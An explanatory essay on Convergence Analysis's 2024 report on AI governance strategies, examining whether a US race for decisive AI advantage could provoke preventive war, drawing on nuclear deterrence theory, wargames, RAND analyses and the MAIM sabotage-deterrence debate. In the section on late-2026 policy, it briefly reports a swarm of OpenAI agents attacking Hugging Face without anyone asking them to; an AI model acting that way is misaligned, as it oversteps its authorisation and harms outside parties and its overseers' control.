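# Does racing for decisive AI advantage invite war? The argument in Convergence Analysis's 2024 report on AI governance strategies

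## The report and the strategy of winning the AI race

The *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, by Sammy Martin, Justin Bullock and Corin Katzke, compares three plans for getting the world safely through the arrival of very powerful AI. Martin was at Polaris Ventures, a grant-making foundation. Bullock and Katzke worked at Convergence Analysis, which in 2024 described itself as an independent, non-profit research organisation. They published the report in December 2024 on online forums where AI safety researchers debate. They wrote it for people who already work on AI policy and have to decide what to push for with Western governments, state legislatures, international summits or AI companies.

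Under Cooperative Development, many developers build AI within national and international rules. The more trustworthy ones try to widely deploy defensive systems against threats such as cyberattacks or engineered diseases before dangerous AI spreads.

Under Strategic Advantage, the US or a coalition of its allies races to be the first to build aligned AI, meaning roughly AI that does what its makers intend. The winner then uses its lead to restrain rogue actors, hostile states and misaligned AI.

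A Global Moratorium would slow or halt development of AI above some level of capability, through international control of large training runs and the chips they need. It is meant to allow more time for safety research, and development could resume later.

The three plans follow the "theories of victory" that Convergence Analysis had sketched earlier. *AI governance needs a theory of victory* describes similar proposals from the first years of nuclear weapons, including an international moratorium and a monopoly enforced by one power alone. Strategic Advantage is the AI version of the monopoly. Martin and colleagues list a higher chance of war among its drawbacks but still keep it as an option, which is hard to understand without knowing what its supporters think they would gain.

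### The terms

Martin and colleagues write about transformative AI (TAI), by which they mean systems that can fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is much stronger. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which argues that a race to ASI is self-defeating, follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in defining ASI as an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Katzke also co-wrote the three-plan report, which came out the same month. Many writers prefer the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they use loosely for something close to TAI.

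A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals. The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* describes one possible way out of a race with China, in which the US builds such an advantage, keeps it under human control and imposes its will without a deal. Katzke and Futerman use the narrower term "decisive military advantage".

Nuclear deterrence has so far kept nuclear powers from gaining a decisive advantage over one another. A state deters attack by credibly threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The threat is credible only if those weapons are likely to survive the enemy's first strike, so states hide them, move them and put them in submarines. This ability to retaliate after a first strike is called second-strike capability. Katzke and Futerman give the example of a war with China that the US might ultimately win but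 will not start, because it might lose a major city. An AI that gave the US a decisive advantage over China or Russia would have to take away their second-strike capability.

The gap between TAI and ASI therefore matters. A machine that can do any remote job would upend the economy, but that definition doesn't imply that its owner could find submarines. Katzke and Futerman wrote about ASI because other states could probably keep rough military parity if TAI spread gradually through economies, as the machines of the Industrial Revolution did. Strategic Advantage aims for dominance through a race to TAI, so it also depends on the leader pulling away faster than others can copy. Martin and colleagues accept this, and think the strategy works best if progress is rapid and perhaps discontinuous, so that a prepared country can leap ahead and stay ahead.

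### What the plan involves

The government takes over the leading AI labs, either formally or in practice. It then spends heavily on computing infrastructure and draws the best researchers into one country or a close alliance. It also protects its lead by holding rivals back with export controls and potentially cyber operations. If all goes well, the project builds aligned TAI first, and the country or coalition behind it becomes what Martin and colleagues call an "accountable global TAI hyperpower".

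Cyber operations against a rival's AI programme are very different from industrial policy, yet the report does little more than mention them. The project would also be "accountable" only in a limited sense. Martin and colleagues list civilian oversight, independent oversight bodies and constitutional limits as features a well-designed project could include, and they describe it as answering to elected governments. This would make it accountable to the coalition's own voters but give no say to the rest of the world, over which the hyperpower would hold its advantage.

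Parts of the plan were already in place in December 2024. The US was funding domestic chip production, expanding military AI projects and looking at the labs more closely as a matter of national security, but it had not nationalised anything.

### Why its supporters want it

Supporters think the prize is so large, and relations between the great powers so bad, that China or some other rival won't keep an agreement in good faith. In their view, a country that restrains itself under such an agreement gives up its lead for nothing.

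Supporters of the strategy also argue that powerful AI may make attacking easier than defending. Martin and colleagues explain that this is likely, at least for a while, because a defence has to reach the whole of society by lawful and consensual means, whereas an attack needs one competent group and a tool that works. If attacking is easier and dangerous capabilities also spread quickly through leaks and copying, supporters see letting them spread and hoping that defences arrive in time as "planning to fail". They think it would be safer to keep the technology in very few hands.

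The worry about attackers and the distrust of rivals are separate arguments, and they support somewhat different policies. The worry about attackers would hold even if China were friendly. It is a reason to limit control of advanced AI to a few actors, but not a reason to favor any particular actor or to hurry. A single international project, which Katzke and Futerman note some people have proposed, would address it just as well. The case for an American race also depends on distrust of rivals.

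Under Cooperative Development, regulators have to get competing companies to behave safely through standards and inspections, whereas the head of a single project can order more alignment research and change course quickly when bad news comes in. Martin and colleagues think this matters most if alignment is moderately hard, meaning that today's training methods would fail but experimental ones, such as probes that read a model's internal workings, would succeed.

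I find this the shakiest of the arguments, because

 a project set up to win a race is under pressure to spend its lead on speed. Martin and colleagues list that pressure among the plan's drawbacks. The precedents don't settle the matter either. Supporters point to the Manhattan Project for its concentrated scientific effort, but Martin and colleagues concede that wartime urgency could override safety there. The supporters' model of a safety-conscious government programme is NASA, which lost two shuttle crews. The argument holds up best where the lead is long: a project two years ahead can afford to stop and check its work, and a project two months ahead probably can't.

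The plan appeals mainly because its supporters doubt that cooperation would succeed without a national project. They expect a scramble among many developers with uneven safety standards, and a single supervised project looks less reckless than that.

### Aschenbrenner, Hammond and Amodei

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published his essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argues that the US needs to win the AI race because AGI is coming soon, the pressure to race is too strong to resist, and ASI "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted by Katzke and Futerman). Accounts differ on how much he is predicting and how much he is recommending. According to *Panda vs. Eagle*, a critical reply, he expects the US government to take control of AGI development by 2028 and wants the country to step up its efforts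 to beat China. According to *Radical Optionality*, he holds that the government must eventually bar private companies from this work and run an "AGI Manhattan Project" itself. On either reading, his argument depends on short timelines and weakens if TAI is decades away. Martin and colleagues warn that a country that starts racing too early speeds up everyone's progress and worsens relations without securing the advantage.

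Martin and colleagues describe the economist Samuel Hammond as mostly making a forecast. He thinks control over AI will eventually centralise, because the alternative is destructive misuse of a technology that favours attackers. Someone could accept this forecast and still see no reason to hurry.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out a third version in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called for an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would "use AI to achieve robust military superiority" and so bring about an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union fell. Katzke and Futerman treat this as a proposal about ASI, though the passage they quote refers only to "AI". The physicist Max Tegmark thinks the whole strategy is flawed and against US security interests. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he reports that Amodei and the RAND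 Corporation, a think tank, use the polite name "entente", while others privately say "hegemony" or "crush China".

The three-plan report's chapter on Strategic Advantage names Aschenbrenner and Hammond but does not use the word "entente". Martin and colleagues list Anthropic among the supporters of Cooperative Development, although its chief executive had called for military superiority two months earlier, so supporters' views do not always fit neatly into one plan.

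In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also backed racing, recommending that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Katzke and Futerman, writing a month later, thought the idea was gaining influence but had not yet changed military or industrial policy much. Most policymakers in Washington wanted a general technological lead over China, which a country can pursue without racing for ASI.

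### Policy and Amodei's position in late 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six large US technology companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) describes the terms for the companies as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), although the White House had taken steps that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

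The present race is between several private companies rather than nationalised labs, and each company is largely responsible for its own safety. This is close to the scramble that supporters of Strategic Advantage say a single national project would prevent. We can therefore learn only a limited amount about the report's plan from how the present race is going.

Amodei has changed his mind about speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason is that since about the summer, AI has been doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, and progress has sped up drastically. He was also alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do. He proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company,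 then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, then attempting to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei (2026) has not changed his mind about who should be ahead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, describes halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" and insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wants the US to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. His position depends largely on those controls, since the US can slow down and stay ahead only if China can't use the time to catch up. In January he had written that China was "several years behind" in producing frontier chips in quantity (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

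Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay. Karpf is warier, and points out that Dario Amodei, who is proposing to set the pace, runs the company that is winning. On the other side, Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, backs Trump's insistence on winning the race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

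Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, similarly questions the danger of a Chinese lead. He agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models would become military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks how China would react if the US obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

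## How a bid for decisive advantage could lead to war

Martin and colleagues are much more confident that Strategic Advantage would fuel an arms race than that it would lead to war. They write that the plan "will assuredly exacerbate or lead to an arms race" with other powers developing TAI. They also expect it to raise tensions in the run-up to TAI and make conflict more likely, though they don't say how much more likely or what kind of conflict they mean. They say the plan could "potentially" provoke a pre-emptive war, and they call the question of whether it would lead to a global war "complex and uncertain".

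An arms race does not necessarily lead to war. The US and the Soviet Union raced for four decades and never fought each other directly. But an arms race is hard to call off, which is why Martin and colleagues describe Strategic Advantage as very difficult to back out of. If the risk of war turned out to be higher than the leading country expected, that country might not be able to stop the race.

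### Preemptive and preventive attacks

By "pre-emptive war", Martin and colleagues mostly seem to mean preventive war. A state makes a preemptive attack to strike first when it believes an enemy is about to attack. It makes a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming much stronger later. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, draws this distinction in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He adds that a preemptive war may be legal, while a merely preventive one usually isn't.

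If China struck American data centres to stop the US from completing an AI system, it would be acting on fear of what the US could do in a year or two, since an unfinished system can't disarm anyone. That would be a preventive attack, which Mueller thinks is the path to conflict most relevant to the AGI race. Katzke and Futerman call such attacks "necessarily preemptive", but they mean only that the attacks would come before the ASI exists. A truly preemptive attack is also possible, for example if the US had finished its system and, during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese leaders became convinced that the US was about to destroy their missiles.

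The difference matters because a government that expects an attack within hours has little to lose by attacking first. A government considering a preventive attack can wait, negotiate, spy or build more weapons. It has to weigh a war now against a danger that may never arrive, so it should need a stronger reason to attack.

Such a government is also harder to reassure, because it has to trust a promise about the future. Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explains why the US might sincerely promise to leave its rivals alone and still not be believed. A country that breaks a promise normally loses money and reputation, but those losses could look trivial to a country that had come to dominate the world. The officials who made the promise might also leave office, or change their minds as the US neared dominance. Patell and Guest note that Robert Powell's work shows a coming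 shift in power can lead to war even when both sides fully know each other's motives and capabilities.

The leader might also attack to keep its monopoly. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, think this is the more likely kind of preventive war, though they rate the overall probability as low. The cyber operations that a leader might use against a rival's AI programme under Strategic Advantage would be a mild version of such an attack.

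### How the threat to deterrence could lead to an attack

Martin and colleagues trace the motive for an attack to nuclear deterrence. The first step in their argument is that AI threatens a rival's second-strike capability. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that AI-based intelligence work might make it much easier to find warheads, missiles and submarines, and that autonomous weapons might quickly knock out these forces or the systems that command them.

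A paper from OpenAI gives a hypothetical example in which, by 2030, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. The US plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last of them first deployed, the science of detecting submarines would already be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected when that submarine was due to retire.

Second, the rival's leaders see this coming and fear that the US will exploit it. Third, they decide to attack before the US can disarm them, because after that their threats would no longer protect them.

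Many kinds of AI lead wouldn't start this process. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state project power widely and subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which would upend the nuclear balance. The motive that Martin and colleagues describe requires a strategic monopoly, or at least the fear of one. They think the danger is greatest if a country pursues AI for explicit military advantage, as it would if it followed Amodei's call for "robust military superiority".

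Martin and colleagues say the outcome would depend on how fast the technology spreads, how much countries trust each other and the wider geopolitical context. In their discussion of Cooperative Development, they explain that if TAI spreads easily, countries that fall behind can catch up, and ordinary deterrence could keep the peace even without strong agreements. If it spreads slowly compared with the pace of AI progress, large gaps open up and the race starts to look winner-take-all.

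Strategic Advantage works best when the leader pulls away quickly and stays ahead, which is also when a rival has most to fear. Trust does little to reduce that fear, since supporters favour the plan partly because they think China won't keep an agreement, and China has little reason to be more trusting of a country that is racing to dominate it.

### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman turn this worry into a fuller argument. They make an internal critique, which means that they grant the assumptions behind racing and ask what follows from them. Their argument about war can be put in six steps:

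1. The first state to build ASI gains a decisive military advantage. For this to be true, ASI has to bring a sudden leap in military power and undermine nuclear deterrents.
2. Governments understand this, act more or less rationally and care most about their own survival.
3. A nuclear-armed rival would therefore see an American ASI project as a threat to its existence.
4. The rival might believe that a limited attack could remove the American lead without starting an all-out war.
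5. It might prefer that gamble to losing its deterrent permanently.
6. So an American race to ASI carries a significant risk of war between great powers.

Supporters of racing need the first two premises. If they reject the first to avoid the conclusion, they also lose their main reason to hurry. The argument is a good one against anyone who wants ASI because it would give total dominance, but it doesn't work against someone who wants military dominance below the nuclear level, or only a stronger economy and better drones.

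The fourth and fifth steps don't come from the supporters of racing, and much of the argument depends on them. Katzke and Futerman concede that provoking full-scale nuclear retaliation would be about as bad for the rival as letting the US finish. So the rival has to believe it has a more limited option, such as cyberattacks, conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, or even tactical nuclear weapons. It also has to believe that the US would accept the damage without escalating very far.

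Their evidence for this is fairly weak. They point out that Russian military planners have discussed limited nuclear strikes, and that China's nuclear build-up has cast doubt on its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Both facts are little evidence about whether China would bomb an American data centre. They have better evidence for the third step, because Chinese strategists already stress that stability depends on each side remaining vulnerable to the other.

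Katzke and Futerman also argue that the US can't escape the problem with better security. If spies can steal the project's research or the trained model itself, rivals can keep pace and the US loses its lead. Security good enough to stop the spies may lead rivals to attack instead. It might also put off talented researchers, and gathering the work in a few protected places would make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

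Spying may only partly work. China might steal enough to stay a year behind the US, which would give it some hope of catching up. Mueller suggests that China might even be content to let the US get to AGI first, copy the results and put them to better use. An attack would then disrupt the work China was hoping to steal.

Katzke and Futerman consider three conditions under which the US could race without a significant risk of war, and reject each of them as a basis for racing:

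- **The rival is unaware of what ASI could do.** In that case it isn't racing either, and the US has no need to beat it. This reply is convincing if the only reason to race is fear of a rival's ASI. It is weaker if the US also wants to get ahead of terrorists or rogue states. But relying on China's ignorance would be unwise anyway. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power after its AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go.
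- **The US keeps the project secret.** An ASI project would need huge amounts of electricity and computing equipment, and rival intelligence agencies could watch its supply chains and researchers. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, points out that the Manhattan Project leaked despite wartime secrecy.
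- **The rival thinks it can win the race.** It would then have less reason to risk a war. But the race would have to be dangerously close, so the US would lose the time for safety work that supporters hope a lead would buy.

Satellites can show that a large data centre exists, but not how good the model inside it is. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* gives the examples of Sputnik in 1957 and the Chinese company DeepSeek, which both surprised Americans. A rival could therefore know that the US was trying to build ASI but not how close it was to succeeding. This uncertainty might make the rival hesitate, or attack too early for fear of missing its chance.

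### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

The first premise of *The Manhattan Trap* is the easiest to doubt. In an essay in the Kreps and colleagues collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI, including superintelligence, is unlikely to undo mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack. To do so, AI would have to enable either a first strike that destroys a rival's ability to retaliate or a nearly perfect defence against the rival's weapons.

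A disarming first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of things could go wrong, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could give a leader a reliable estimate of the odds of success.

The defender can also make an attack harder by building decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks and choosing between plans at random. Even a very intelligent machine can't predict a coin flip in a private room without physical information about the flip. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal and the US could put them in Lake Superior.

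Defence has similar problems. Fearon points out that a state facing a perfect missile shield could still try to smuggle small nuclear bombs into the enemy's country, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Concern about American missile defences seems to have contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that those defences couldn't stop.

Deterrence would survive even if an attacker missed only a small share of its target's weapons. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote an article on AI and nuclear deterrence for *Foreign Affairs*, told 80,000 Hours that deterrence is a key check on technologically powerful states. Rodriguez, who interviewed them, summarises their view that even a 95 percent effective first strike would leave the stakes unchanged. If that means destroying 95 percent of the warheads, a country with 600 would still have 30 left.

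The best reply to Fearon is that rivals may not have time to protect their forces. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could allow one nuclear power to disarm its rivals. A forum post, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, explains that past experience may be a poor guide because military technology has so far advanced slowly enough for rivals to protect their forces. AI could automate weapons research and put one country years or decades ahead before the others could respond.

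Fearon's partial answer is that the leader would face delays too, because even brilliant designs would have to go through factories, training and military bureaucracies. Some countermeasures, such as decoys, also seem quicker to build than a system for destroying an entire nuclear arsenal. He is probably right that no government could be confident of escaping retaliation after a first strike. But Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept, in Rodriguez's summary, that very fast AI progress could open "windows of vulnerability" before other states adapt.

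But the rival only has to believe that such a window is opening for a war to start. Martin and colleagues describe the motive as a "perception" that AI could undermine a second strike. If Fearon is right, attacking because of that perception would be a mistake, but governments make such mistakes. Mueller gives the example of Japan, which started a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation.

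Still, a vague fear may not be enough to make a government risk nuclear war. Patell and Guest point out that a rival might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the US is on track to get one, or that the US would use it to destroy its rivals. Suppose Chinese leaders thought the first claim had a one in two chance of being true, and that each later claim had the same chance if the earlier ones were true. They would then put the chance of the outcome they fear at one in eight. That is still frightening, but a war would also put their survival at risk. They might also have another reason to wait if they expected an American lead to be temporary.

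AI Frontiers describes China's choice as one between permanent subordination and military action. By Fearon's argument, China could instead protect its nuclear forces. This would probably be cheaper and safer than attacking the US, and so a more natural first response.

Fearon accepts that efforts to restore a threatened deterrent could bring a risky arms race, and that hopes of a successful first strike could make both sides more fearful in a crisis. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that weaker states losing ground might automate their decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. So even if Fearon is right about deterrence, Martin and colleagues could be right about the arms race and the higher risk of conflict. Fearon gives much less support to the idea that a rival would deliberately attack an AI project.

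### Would a gradual lead be safer?

A slow race would give rivals time to copy the leader's technology and protect their nuclear weapons. But Katzke and Futerman point out that if one country still managed to pull away, the others would see it coming and could intervene long before its advantage was complete.

Whether the extra time makes an attack less likely depends partly on whether small leads grow. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that a small lead could expand rapidly once one side automates AI research. A race that looked gradual for years might then speed up near the end. If China expected this, even a modest American lead could worry it, and it would have had years to plan a response.

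The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the long, uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival, because governments that don't know what their rivals can do may assume the worst. She would prefer faster development, with enough openness for each side to follow the other's progress, and hopes that AGI would help leaders predict how a crisis might unfold.

Openness would help if it showed that the race was close, or that neither side could threaten the other's nuclear forces, but it would give China a clearer reason to attack if it showed that China was losing badly. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who also contributed to the collection, worries that when the strategic situation can change within weeks or months, leaders may think they have very little time left to act.

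A gradual lead is probably safer than a sudden one. It gives a rival more time to attack, but also more time to catch up, hide its submarines and discover that its deterrent still works, so the rival can usually safely wait another month. The exception is a slow-growing lead that the rival can't realistically close or defend against, because each month of waiting then leaves it weaker.

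## Whether a rival would attack

No government is known to have attacked a rival's AI programme for fear of being dominated. The evidence on whether one would comes from role-playing games, theories about why states go to war, and the judgements of experts, who disagree widely. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang among those who think preventive conflict most likely, and Burdette and his co-authors among those who think it least likely.

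### The Intelligence Rising games

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams of players represent the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, the teams choose policies and research projects without knowing the others' choices. They work towards "radically transformative AI", which is roughly AGI. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

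In "quite a few games" (Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't give a count), the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from winning the race. Their example is a joint cyber operation by China and Tencent to halt Alphabet's research or steal the results. Some games ended in military conflict, and in a few of them players used nuclear weapons. The games left the facilitators much more worried that an AI race could lead to direct military conflict.

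At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to. The groups came from AI companies, think tanks, insurers and university courses, among other places. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, which takes a strong interest in AI risk.

This is weak evidence about real governments. The players were mostly Europeans and Americans, so the teams playing China were guessing how Chinese leaders would behave. Starting a war had no consequences for them outside the game, and an attack near the end left little time for retaliation. The designers had also made radically transformative AI the top level of the game's technology tree, so players knew it was possible. The same three people helped design the game, judged the players' moves and later recalled what had happened, with standard written records for only 17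 of the 43 games. They acknowledge that they may have steered the stories.

The games may be a better guide to what governments would try before war. Stealing AI models or research secrets was one of the most common moves, and players seemed to regard cyberattacks as a smaller breach of norms than military force. If real governments feel the same way, they would probably try hacking long before bombing. But theft could also lead to a fight. When the side with better hackers stole the other's research on the final turn, the race suddenly became close and sometimes escalated.

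*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to build it wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. A more aggressive response need not mean an attack, but participants looking at the same events recommended different responses because they had different beliefs about what AGI was.

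### The conditions for a preventive attack

Beliefs are also central to the framework that Burdette and Demelash developed at RAND. They ask when states generally fight preventive wars and apply the answer to three AGI scenarios, so their conclusions are expert judgement guided by theory. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) quotes the four variables in the final version of their paper.

Whether a rival would attack depends partly on how much its leaders expect AGI to shift the balance of power. An attack is most likely if they think AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country to stay ahead. An attack is less likely if AGI spreads slowly and rivals have time to catch up.

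Leaders would also have to believe that an attack would work. This is easier to believe if AGI depends on a few enormous data centres than if the work is spread over many protected sites with spare capacity. Even a successful strike might achieve less than the attacker hoped, because it wouldn't destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere or the researchers' knowledge of how to build another.

The third variable is how much harm the attacker would suffer, which could be enormous between nuclear powers. The last is whether leaders expect a conflict anyway, either a war or extreme demands from a rival that has grown stronger. If a government expects to fight eventually, it has less reason to wait until it is weaker.

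A deliberate attack becomes plausible when all four variables favor it. Leaders would have to believe both that AGI will leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction and that they can prevent this by force without starting a general war. The RAND researchers write that such leaders "might roll the iron dice" and attack.

The final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps the working paper's conclusions that war is unlikely overall and that a leader defending its monopoly is more likely to attack than a rival. One plausible reason is that a country with a monopoly knows what AGI can do, and may have AI tools that make an attack easier and more likely to succeed. This is a problem for supporters of Strategic Advantage, who want the winner to use its lead to restrain hostile states. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the risk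 of war would continue after the US won the race, and the US would be the country most tempted to attack.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Persuading leaders that AI will transform the balance of power may make them more likely to attack. But leaders who know little about AI can't prepare for it, and they may panic if they learn of its importance during a crisis.

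### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to act against a rival's AI project, and hope this expectation will keep the peace. In March 2025 they named the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

If the US made a bid for superintelligence, China's leaders would have reason to fear for their survival, whether the US kept control of the system and might use it against them, or lost control of it. They would therefore try to disable the project before it succeeded. They could start with covert operations to degrade the AI's training, and go as far as physical attacks on data centres. If the US expects this, it has little to gain from making the bid. The same reasoning would deter China from making its own.

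Katzke and Futerman treat a similar prediction as a reason not to race, while Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that the threat of sabotage can deter states from racing.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) answered them from RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Michael Mazarr restated their objections in February 2026 in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither the US nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. He also argues that neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which an AI project becomes intolerable. Finally, he argues that a country that thinks it can reach superintelligence before the attack arrives has a reason to hurry, since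 it could then block the attack.

Mazarr also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards, and he and his colleagues fear that MAIM would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could attack first and escape retaliation. Under MAIM, both sides would constantly threaten to attack first, and would study each other's research for signs that it was time to do so.

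Other critics share some of these doubts. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney called their reply *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, wrote about the changes MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in an essay, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. As the title suggests, they defend MAIM partly by comparing it with the alternatives. Patell and Guest quote them as writing that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them". If that is true, promises of good behaviour won't keep the peace, and a dangerous system of threats may still be better than none.

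If progress is fairly steady, the defenders have a reasonable case that China could see the US getting close. IAPS expects that a transition to ASI lasting months or years would probably give China time to notice and respond, though an unexpected breakthrough in algorithms could surprise it. Knowing when to attack would be harder because there is no clear threshold, and this remains a serious problem for the defenders' case.

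The critics' objections also differ in what they imply about the risk of war. If nobody believes the threat of sabotage, it won't deter a race, but it is unlikely to start many wars either. The worst case is that Washington doubts the threat enough to go ahead with the race and Beijing means it enough to act. Vague thresholds and poor intelligence make this misjudgement more likely.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to model the race. He extends the model to include dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or misaligned AI, which could create conditions for cooperation to stop the technology from spreading. We can't learn from the model whether real governments value the outcomes as its players do.

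### Would a nuclear power take the risk?

Matthew Rendall and two co-authors oppose racing in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, but they give several reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to eliminate a rival's AI programme. Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine a state bombing a rival's data centres, which would mean attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. They cite Wildeford and Delaney, as well as Burdette and Demelash, on this point.

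The first of these reasons is getting weaker. By September 2026 the US president had signed an accord on "super intelligence", so the idea had at least reached the head of one government. The others still seem strong. Any leader would struggle to explain to the public, or to allies, why they had risked nuclear war to stop a company from training a computer model.

Rendall and colleagues respond to these doubts by citing the Cuban missile crisis. In 1962 the US was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a state might take that risk again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's leading AI systems were clearly going through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster.

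The Cuban missile crisis shows that a government can accept a serious risk of nuclear war to stop a shift in power. But President Kennedy had photographs of the missiles and could demand that the Soviet Union remove them from Cuba. A Chinese leader worried about American AI would have much vaguer evidence and no equally simple demand to make. Kennedy also chose a naval blockade over an air strike, and the two sides reached a deal. China might likewise threaten action and bargain before it attacked anything.

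Rendall and colleagues also describe how leaders could misjudge their chances of winning. Leaders can count planes and missiles, but can't count AI capabilities the same way. One side might also have secretly hacked the other's systems before a crisis. Each government could then enter the confrontation thinking it was likely to win.

### Reassuring the rival

Patell and Guest say that a rival's greatest fear is "trampling", in which the US would use a decisive advantage to threaten that country's survival. To make an attack less tempting, they propose "restraint", meaning that the US would show in advance that it won't trample its rivals even if it becomes able to.

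They use a simple model to show when reassurance fails. Suppose a rival would suffer a loss of *c* from a preventive war and a larger loss of *V* from being trampled. The US is peaceful now, but there is a probability *p* that its leaders will have become aggressive by the time they gain a decisive advantage. If the rival waits, its expected loss is *p* × *V*, so it will prefer to attack if *p* is greater than *c*/*V*.

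If the war would be a quarter as bad as being trampled, the rival attacks once it thinks the chance of American aggression is above 25 percent. If the war would be 90 percent as bad, because it would probably turn nuclear, the rival attacks only if it thinks that chance is above 90 percent. The one-in-eight chance from the earlier example would justify an attack only if the war were less than an eighth as bad as being trampled.

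The model assumes that an attack always works, which strengthens the case for attacking. If an attack worked only half the time, and a failed attack harmed the rival as much as a successful one and left the danger unchanged, each threshold would double. The rival facing a probable nuclear war would then never attack, because its threshold would be 180 percent and no probability can exceed 100 percent.

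In the model, gestures of goodwill might also achieve little. The US could spend a lot of money to signal that it is peaceful, but an aggressive US would have at least as much reason to spend the same amount, since it would want to avoid being attacked while it built its advantage. A promise is more reassuring if breaking it brings a penalty, but the penalty has to be at least as large as the gains from dominance.

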